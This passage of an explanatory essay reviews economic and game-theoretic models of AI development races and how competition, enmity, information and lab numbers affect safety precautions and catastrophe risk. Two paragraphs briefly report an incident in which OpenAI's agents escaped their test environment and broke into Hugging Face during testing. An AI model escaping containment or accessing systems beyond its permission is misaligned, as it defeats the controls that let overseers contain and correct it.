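The model assumes that any agent can act without the others' consent, that each relies on its own judgement of the common good, that their errors are independent, and that the action has the same value whoever takes it. AI fits the first condition as long as several developers can train a dangerous system. It fits the others less well. Developers run similar tests and read the same research, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a lone error is less likely. The danger of a training run also depends on which developer carries it out. And a developer that expects to profit may go ahead even when it expects the world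 to be worse off, so the risk could be higher than the curse alone implies.

In principle, an agent can correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting anyone, by asking what the action would be worth if all the others had looked at the evidence and decided against it. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, in which the action is as likely to be good as bad, each of four agents should act only if its own estimate is above 1. An AI developer would find this advice hard to follow, because it can't tell why its rivals are holding back. They may have judged the training run too dangerous, or they may be waiting for chips.

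### When only the winner matters

In the "first" version of the argument, a catastrophe depends on whether the developer that gets there first is careless. If a tenth of developers are careless and carelessness doesn't affect speed, the chance that the first is careless is 10 per cent, whether there are ten developers or fifty. Adding developers therefore doesn't push the chance of catastrophe towards certainty, as it does in the "any" version.

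The chance changes if careless developers tend to be faster or slower than the rest. Suppose one of ten developers is careless. If skipping controls makes it three times as likely to win as each rival, it has a 25 per cent chance of winning. If its carelessness comes from bad management that also spoils its research, and it is only a third as likely to win as each rival, its chance is under 4 per cent. The "first" version therefore depends heavily on whether the developers that neglect safety are good at building AI. The "any" version depends on it less, since an incompetent developer may still catch up eventually.

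Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that the most reckless companies can still be a threat, because cutting corners often makes a company more competitive. They make this case in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played it down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were giants in highly competitive industries and still are. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a July 2025 headline about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, winning a US Department of Defense contract while its most advanced chatbot was identifying itself as Adolf Hitler.

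These examples refute the claim that reckless companies are always incompetent, but they don't show how often recklessness and incompetence go together. Volkswagen and Boeing come to mind because they are huge, whereas nobody would think to cite a carmaker whose shortcuts ruined it in its second year. The cases also don't establish that cutting corners kept either company competitive, since both had been successful for decades and could survive enormous settlements. The xAI contract is evidence that bad behaviour doesn't necessarily drive customers away, but it is weak evidence about whether xAI could reach superintelligence before its rivals.

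The Hugging Face incident is more relevant because it involved a company at the frontier of AI. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment partly because they were capable enough to find a way out. A company with less capable agents and the same safeguards might have had no incident. This suggests that capability and weak controls could go together even if the leading company doesn't cut corners. More capable systems need stronger controls, so if two companies have identical safeguards, the leader's are more likely to be inadequate. This effect could be offset if the companies that are best at building AI are also the best at controlling it.

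A fairer test than a list of scandals would rate every developer separately on its controls and its capability, then check whether the leading developers' controls were better or worse than their capability required. This test would still cover only a few companies, and a change of leadership at one of them could alter the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares are not reassured by competent leaders for a more fundamental reason, which is that they think no team using anything like current methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They regard even the more cautious companies as reckless. If they are right, *p* is close to 1 for every developer able to build a superintelligence, so one such developer is enough to cause a catastrophe and it hardly matters who wins the race. The dispute about reckless but incompetent companies matters mainly to people who think a careful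 developer could build one safely.

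## Models in which developers choose their safety level once

Competition can also change how careful the winner is. Bostrom argued that rival projects would give up safety to get ahead, but he did not say how much. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) calculates this with a model simple enough to solve by hand. In the model, each developer, or team, chooses its precautions once, before anyone knows who will win.

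### How the race works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions have no direct effect on the outcome, so this is the "first" version of the argument.

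The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 10, dropping them gains the team only a tenth as much as that rise in capability would.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, as the American officials do in Katzke and Futerman's example.

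The model's solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, because it rules out only improvements a team could make alone.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With nothing to distinguish them, the teams all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's victory is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is ε*es*/µ. The cut also raises the probability that its AI fails by ε, which matters only if the team wins,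 so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*).

With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams therefore choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. The benefit of lowering safety is the same in both cases, but a team with four rivals expects to win, and so to run the added risk of disaster, only a fifth of the time. The two teams would each prefer that both choose complete safety, which would double each one's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5. But either could then gain by lowering its safety by a small amount ε, because the better chance of winning would add about ε to its expected payoff and the higher risk of disaster would subtract only about half of that.

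In another version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With two teams, and µ and *e* again equal to 1, neither has a reason to change if each sets its safety at half its capability. A team with capability *x* then wins with probability *x*. If it cuts its safety, *s*, by a small amount ε, it also beats rivals that are up to 2ε more capable, because those rivals use half of any extra capability for safety. It gains 2ε*s* from the extra wins and loses ε*x* from the added risk in races it would have won anyway. These are equal when *s* is *x*/2. The higher of two random capabilities averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent.

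When everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to that team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With µ and *e* equal to 1, the gap averages 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five, so the chance of disaster is 67 per cent and 83 per cent respectively.

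The general results are:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster when µ is small | Chance of disaster when µ is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], if µ < *en* − *e* + 1 | (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/[(*n* + 1)µ^*n*] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)], if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*] |

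### The most capable team wins anyway

The most capable team wins in all three of the model's equilibria. When teams know no one's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, so the most capable one has the highest score. Teams that know only their own capability take more precautions the more capable they are, but not enough to lose their advantage. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader keeps just enough of its lead to stop the second team from overtaking it. The race makes the winner careless, but the same team would have won if they had all been completely safe.

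The more careful team can win the race and still be likely to cause a disaster. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.4 and 0.8, each knows only its own, and µ and *e* both equal 1. They choose safety levels of 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. The less careful team loses and builds nothing dangerous, while the more capable team wins with an AI that has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

The losing team still affects the risk, because the leader chooses its safety level according to what that team might do. If both teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If a regulator forced only the weaker team to take complete precautions, the leader could do the same and still win. The risk would fall to zero even though the rule didn't apply to the team that builds the AI. The model therefore combines the "first"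 version of the argument, since only the winner can cause a disaster, with the "pace-setter" version, since the winner is careless because of its rivals.

### Enmity, numbers and information

The following table applies the formulas to several cases:

| µ | *e* | Teams | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if they know their own capability | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
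| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. For two teams that know nothing, with µ equal to 1, halving *e* removes the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Raising µ also helps, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage. But Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, since it depends mostly on the technology, except by steering research towards approaches that reward risk-taking less.

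The race is more dangerous when teams know something about their capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by neglecting safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close could lose the race by being careful. A team that knows neither has less reason to take risks. It is less clear whether teams should know one another's capabilities as well as their own. When µ is 2 and *e* is 1, the risk is lower if they know only their own, but when µ is 1 and *e* is 0.5, it is lower if they know everyone's.

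More teams usually mean more risk, but the last two rows of the table contain an exception. When teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 to 1 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five. If the teams know everyone's capability, the same change raises the risk from 10 to 22 per cent, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival.

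### When carelessness does pick the winner

Cutting corners leaves the order of the teams unchanged partly because they differ in ability and all respond to the race in the same way. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead assume that developers are equally able and that some ignore safety. In their main example, an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, so it always beats a safe rival. It also has some probability *p* of a setback in which it loses everything it has gained.

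In this evolutionary model, developers in a population of 100 tend to copy whichever strategies have done best, rather than calculate an equilibrium. The three strategies are to be safe every time, to be unsafe every time, and to start safe and then copy the rival's last move.

When the prize is close and very large, two comparisons explain most of the results. The first compares two safe developers with two unsafe ones. Each pair shares the prize, but the unsafe pair gets it 1.5 times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − *p*. Both developers do better being safe if 1 is greater than 1.5(1 − *p*), which means *p* is above 33 per cent. The second compares being safe with being unsafe for a developer that is equally likely to meet either kind. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Over one meeting with each kind, a safe developer therefore gets half a prize in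 total, and an unsafe one gets 1.5(1 − *p*) times one and a half prizes. Being safe is then better only if *p* is above 78 per cent. When *p* is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers end up unsafe even though they would all do better if they were all safe.

With five developers, the upper limit rises from 78 to 94 per cent. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins. In the "first" version, extra developers don't make a careless winner more likely as long as carelessness has no effect on speed. But if a careless developer always beats a careful one in that version, the winner is careless whenever at least one developer is. With five independent developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of being careless, that happens 41 per cent of the time, the same as in the "any" version.

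Han and colleagues warn that regulation would be harmful when *p* is below 33 per cent, because the developers would then be better off rushing. This holds only if welfare is measured, as in their model, by the developers' average payoff. A 30 per cent chance of a setback may be worth taking for a company that would lose only its earnings, but not for people who could die. In their version with shared setbacks, other developers lose earnings too, but harm to everybody else still isn't counted. The pressure to be unsafe also depends on the prize being near. If it is remote and developers live mostly on what they earn along the way, safe strategies usually take over unless setbacks are fairly unlikely.

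### One reckless player among several

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models something closer to the "any" version. Every player ends up with some form of the technology, and the loosest restrictions chosen by any player determine the chance of a catastrophe for all of them. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger, which improves the player's chance of winning a prize if there is no catastrophe.

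A player whose restrictions are stricter than a rival's can loosen them to match without adding any risk, and doing so raises its chance of winning. In any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, all of them therefore have the same level of restriction. Whether that level is stable depends on the player that most wants to win, since it has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions further.

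Suppose there are three players, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the cube of its strength. If they all value victory at a hundredth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, the formula in Polborn's numerical example gives a risk of about 0.7 per cent. If one of them values victory at a tenth of that loss, the risk rises to 6 per cent, the same as if all three did. This strongly supports the idea that one reckless developer can be enough, but the effect depends on the two more cautious players, who respond by taking the same risks as the reckless one.

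These figures are for the safest equilibrium. A complete lack of restraint is also always an equilibrium, because nobody can reduce the risk alone once a rival has abandoned all restrictions. Polborn cites Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 argument that the best equilibrium is a natural one for players to coordinate on in such games. That is plausible when players can talk or see one another's moves, and less plausible when they work in secret.

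More players make this race safer. In the same example, with everyone valuing victory at a tenth, the risk is about 6.7 per cent for two players and 4.5 per cent for five. Loosening restrictions slightly is less likely to bring victory against four rivals than against one, but a player that causes a catastrophe dies however many rivals it has. Polborn's players suffer from their own recklessness whether or not they win, but in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, a team's own precautions matter only if it wins, so extra rivals reduce its reason to be careful.

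### Dividing the same resources among more firms

The following year, Polborn reached a different conclusion about the effect of the number of firms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

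When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects a net loss from reaching AGI. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the firm that gets there first, that a disaster costs every firm 1,000, and that whoever wins has a 12 per cent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 88 − 120, or −32. But a firm that drops out still faces the 12 per cent chance of disaster from whichever rival wins, so dropping out is worth −120. Each firm therefore prefers winning at a loss to letting a rival take the same risk. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, this could explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology and call for regulation while investing billions in it.

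The critical number of firms also affects whether limiting their resources helps. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical number. With fewer firms than that, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so a cap on computing power could backfire. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public project can sometimes help.

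Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that more labs increase total risk in the cases he calibrates, although the labs in his model choose how fast to develop. Competition may also delay deployment. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), *AI Safety and Competition*, firms sometimes rush to be first and sometimes wait to learn from a rival's experiment without taking the risk themselves.

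The models disagree about how the number of competitors affects safety because they make different assumptions about whether a new competitor brings its own resources or divides up existing ones, and about whether a developer suffers from its own carelessness when another developer wins. Mergers would be more clearly useful if only the winner's system were dangerous than if any developer's system could cause a catastrophe. Even Polborn, though, finds that a single developer would choose more safety than two competitors.

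### Luck and the danger from laggards

A more capable AI developer might still lose because a rival has a better idea or a luckier training run. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in score makes victory very likely. A perfectly decisive race gives the same results as the original model. If luck determines the winner nearly completely, a state gains almost nothing by cutting corners on safety, so both take full precautions.

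Their example of a race becoming more decisive is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government could see what more spending would achieve. Similarly, a predictable route to superintelligence, where more chips reliably mean an earlier arrival, would put more pressure on safety than a route that depended on a chance discovery.

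Luck weakens two of the original results. The less capable state can now win, and when capabilities are public it may have taken fewer precautions than its rival. Luck also makes openness safer. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge unless the race was highly decisive, because states that discovered a large gap competed less hard. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to the missile race of the late 1950s, in which the United States rushed because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviets had four.

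They also relax the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since a losing state may run dangerous tests before the race ends. This makes both states less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. For two states that know nothing about their capabilities, with µ and *e* equal to 1 and no luck, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. A race in the "any" version could therefore be worse than one in the "first" version, both because more developers can cause a disaster and because each has less reason to prevent one.

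In the original model, a close race is the most dangerous kind when teams know everyone's capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes conditions in which a wide gap is worse. In its model, two states choose again in each period as they learn more about a technology. A state at the highest of three knowledge levels can use the technology safely. At the lower two levels, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at the middle level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

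A state that is one level behind has no safer version. If it badly wants to avoid losing and its crude version has a reasonable chance of working, it deploys that version at once. Catching up would let it get the same performance with less risk, so in this case the race is safer when the two states are level. If enmity is moderate or the crude version rarely works, the state that is behind waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. The most dangerous rival is therefore one that is behind but still has a chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found signs of a similar effect among human players, though only in exploratory analyses.

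Better safety technology can also increase the danger in this model. In one example with low enmity, Stafford and colleagues vary the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys its most powerful version. Above about 20 per cent, neither the leader nor the laggard deploys anything while there is a gap between them. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy immediately. With the example's other figures unchanged, reducing the chance of disaster per deployment from 21 to 16 per cent raises the overall chance from about 4 to 17 per cent. Once states are deploying at every stage, further improvements reduce the danger. The problem is less common when enmity is high, because the states would have deployed anyway.

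### Which results hold up

Enmity, the desire to beat a rival, has the most consistent effect on risk. In every one of these models where it varies, stronger enmity leaves risk unchanged or raises it, regardless of how the model treats luck, the number of developers and information. Risk also generally rises when cutting corners improves a developer's chances by more. A belief that the winner of the AI race will gain a decisive strategic advantage makes losing seem worse, so it could make the race more dangerous even if the belief were false.

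The effects of limiting the number of developers or publishing their capabilities depend much more on the details. Either could be good policy, but the general idea of a race isn't enough to show that it is. The claim that a close race is the most dangerous is also false when a capable but trailing developer is desperate enough.

All the models assume that at least some precautions slow a developer down or weaken its technology, so they can't be used to answer Brundage's objection that customers may prefer a safe product. Competition encourages any precaution that improves a developer's chances. The models apply to the precautions that would still hurt a developer's chances after it has adopted all the helpful ones.

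None of the percentages is a forecast, and small changes in what developers believe can alter them greatly. For example, the two teams that know nothing face a 50 per cent chance of disaster even though they understand the risks perfectly. If both thought the danger was half its real size, they would see half as much added risk in cutting corners, and more benefit, because they would expect the winner's AI to be safer. They would keep cutting until they had no precautions left, and disaster would be certain. Overconfidence would therefore add to a problem that competition can create without it.

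## Models in which developers can slow down and respond to rivals

In the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, each team fixes its precautions at the start and cannot react to its rivals. Real developers can watch a rival's releases, postpone a training run and resume it later. That could weaken the argument, because a company might hold back if it expected its rival to do the same. Two economic models from autumn 2026 let developers choose how fast to go. In one, two firms can restrain themselves without government intervention if the danger is great enough. In the other, which is more detailed, three labs keep racing despite a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

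### How restraint can pay

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. A year of racing adds one unit to a firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. When it is above, both face a hazard rate λ of disaster, which stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The less capable firm adds nothing to the hazard, however close behind it is.

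Until a disaster happens, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Its profit is proportional to e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under *racing*, both firms always advance at full speed. Under *pacing*, their speed depends on their positions relative to each other and to the safety threshold. Two level firms race up to the threshold and then advance at speed *g*, the speed at which safety advances. If they start a little above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, but if they start far above it, they race because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that is behind races to catch up, which adds no danger. The leader does whatever benefits it most, which may be to pause at once, to race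 a little further first or, if safety is far behind, never to pause.

Suppose racing raises a firm's own profits by 40 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 per cent a year, safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. Profits then grow by 20 per cent a year if both firms race, and by 10 per cent a year with no danger if both pace. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms prefer that both race if the hazard is below 10 per cent a year.

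A firm that slows down alone gives up more. If its rival will race for ever, slowing to half speed costs it half of its own 40 per cent, and its rival keeps eating into its profits either way. A leader in that position slows down only if the hazard is above 20 per cent a year. These two limits divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Hazard in the example | General condition | Which strategies are equilibria |
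|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| 10% to 20% a year | Between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| Above 20% a year | λ > (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing. With a hazard of 15 per cent and a discount rate of 25 per cent a year, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 5. But a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival draws level and then races. It earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough to deter a purely profit-seeking firm. The firms can avoid racing if both pace and each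 threatens to race for ever once the other stops pacing.

When the hazard is above the upper limit, a leader slows down even if it expects no help. It alone determines the danger, so dropping back to the threshold removes the hazard completely until its rival catches up. The rival then has the same reason to stay at the threshold, since a disaster would end its profits too. Each firm protects the other by protecting its own profits, without a regulator or a contract. The firms in the model care only about profit, and restraint would be easier still if they also cared about harm to the public.

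Faster safety research helps too. If safety advances at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the limits in the example fall to 5 and 10 per cent, so firms facing a 15 per cent hazard move from the middle region to the one where only pacing is an equilibrium. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years. If profits grow fast enough, though, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing, so they may not prefer the safest path.

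All this requires both firms to believe in the danger. If the true hazard is 25 per cent but one firm thinks it is 5 per cent, that firm will race past the threshold whatever its rival does. The cautious firm can delay the danger while it is ahead, but once its rival overtakes it, slowing down no longer reduces the risk.

### Hidden progress and distrust

Companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, so a rival may find out too late that a race has started. Fudenberg and Koh study this by adding a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. A firm that starts racing in secret makes progress for the whole delay before its rival can notice. The rival may then race as well, but it never catches up.

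The delay the firms can tolerate depends on the hazard. In the example above, with a hazard of 11 per cent, pacing survives only if the delay is about eight months or less. At 15 per cent it survives a delay of up to four years, and above 20 per cent it survives any delay. Below 10 per cent the firms would not pace even with a very short delay. By the weaker standard of a Nash equilibrium, racing from a level start is also stable at any delay and any hazard. If two level firms expect each other to race, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

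Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by giving an evaluator such as METR access to their research. Their model assumes that an AI system creates no hazard until the firm deploys it, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. The case for openness may therefore be stronger than the model implies.

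*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop only once, permanently, and that learn of a rival's stop after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, firms that would both prefer to stop together may race until disaster. Distrust can be worse than slow detection. If the firms suspect strongly enough that their rival is the kind of developer that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both are willing to stop.

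The suspicion has to be very strong in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example. If its unit of time is taken to be a year, a race leads to disaster after one year on average. When a firm takes an average of two years to learn that its rival has stopped, disaster is inevitable only if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If each firm puts that chance at 50 per cent, the chance that two willing firms never stop is at most about 4 per cent. Other assumptions would give other numbers, but the example shows that firms may not need much trust when stopping removes a large danger.

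Faster detection doesn't always help firms that distrust each other. Each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so a plan to stop at the same time can fail.

### Three labs in a takeoff with numbers

Gan models a race between three labs in more detail. Capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning, to 1, when it is better than human scientists in every field. Writing Ḟ for the increase in capability per month, progress follows the equation

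Ḟ = φ(*F*)(*xK*)^ε

where *K* is a lab's computing power, *x* is the share it spends on making AI more capable, and φ(*F*) is how productive research is with AI of the current level. Computing power doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive between the start and the end of the takeoff. The exponent ε is one half, so four times as much computing makes research only twice as fast.

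The hazard at each lab depends on capability, speed and safety knowledge, *S*:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*)Ḟ]e^(−*S*)

The term *h*(*F*) is the danger of using a model of capability *F*, which continues even if research stops. The term *k*(*F*)Ḟ is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. If *H* is the total hazard over the takeoff, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

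Labs that go more slowly therefore reach each level with more safety knowledge, but spend longer exposed to the hazard there. A year of safety research with 5 per cent of a lab's computing reduces the hazard at every later level by about 64 per cent, so in Gan's main case the added knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs that acted together would choose not to slow down.

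Each lab chooses its research share once and keeps it for the whole takeoff. It takes its rivals' shares into account, but it can't change speed if one of them pulls ahead. Finishing early brings a lab its rewards sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

In Gan's model, three racing labs put half of their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures are inputs rather than estimates, and all but the research share come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The forecasting group offered them "for the sake of example" and was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan assumed the 50 per cent research share, then adjusted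 the strength of the contest for the prize until racing labs would choose that share.

The model's contribution is to calculate how much would change under other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it creates, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
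| No contest, but each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay the finish by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule sets the research share that gives the three labs the highest total payoff. Computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so a share of 0.06 per cent at the end is more than a lab's entire stock at the beginning. Most of the reduction in risk comes from years of delay, since the best rule with a one-year limit still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. The rule also excludes losses to everyone outside the labs, which would justify even more caution.

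### The contest and the shared hazard

The labs race for two reasons. A lab that finishes earlier takes some of its rivals' chance of winning the prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan compares these two reasons by asking when a lab would accept one more month of delay.

Let *V* be the reduction in total hazard if all *N* labs finish a month later. If only one lab delays, the reduction is *V*/*N*. In exchange, that lab waits a month longer for its rewards, which costs it the monthly discount rate *r*, and loses some of its chance of winning. The second cost is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake and κ measures how much an early finish matters. Delay is worthwhile for the lab if

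*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

In the main case, *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25 per cent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half. A racing lab therefore accepts another month only if *V* is at least 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule, all the labs get the full reduction in hazard and none falls behind in the contest, so a *V* of 0.25 per cent is enough.

Most of the 8.3 per cent comes from the contest, largely because of how Gan fitted the model. Discounting and the shared hazard account for only 0.75 per cent, so the contest has to make up the rest for labs to choose the assumed research share. The effect on the chance of catastrophe is more informative, though it depends on which cause one removes first.

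If the contest is removed first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards supplies only 39 per cent of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest supplies 65 per cent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private benefit of speed, including the prize, three times as much weight.

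The answer also depends on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the improvement when it is removed first and 20 per cent when it is removed second. Its average share is 44 per cent, so the shared hazard matters more on average. Removing either cause would greatly reduce the risk in the main case, but the model does not show that commercial rivalry is the main cause of dangerous speed in general.

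### More labs, one careful lab and open publication

In Gan's model, adding labs makes the race faster. Two labs would put 11 per cent of their computing into capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs would put in 95 per cent, the model's maximum, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 per cent chance. Gan assumes here that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the whole increase in risk comes from stronger incentives to race. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

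One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all three labs. If one lab adopts the 0.06 per cent share by itself, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Most of the fall comes from the restrained lab's own lower hazard. Even if its rivals hadn't slowed down, the chance would have fallen to 61 per cent.

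Rivals may not slow down in other circumstances. The prize in Gan's main case is worth three times as much as the rest of a lab. If it were worth a little less, a slight slowdown by one of the three labs would make the other two speed up. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the common pace would also fail, because each would gain by breaking it.

In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. They would all advance together, so there would be no contest to get ahead. Each lab's research would also raise the danger at every lab, including itself, so each would take the whole danger into account when choosing its pace.

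Gan presents this as an ideal case. A delay in publication would give the publishing lab a head start, research that stayed private would revive some of the competition, and foreign rivals could also use the findings. The model also treats all developers as equally safe, so it leaves out the risk that open publication gives a developer with weak controls a capability it would otherwise lack.

Gan applies the results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in the model it doesn't slow the race, but it could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If every lab used 25 per cent of its computing for safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, a slightly larger reduction than one lab achieves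 by almost stopping its capability research. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be only 4 per cent.

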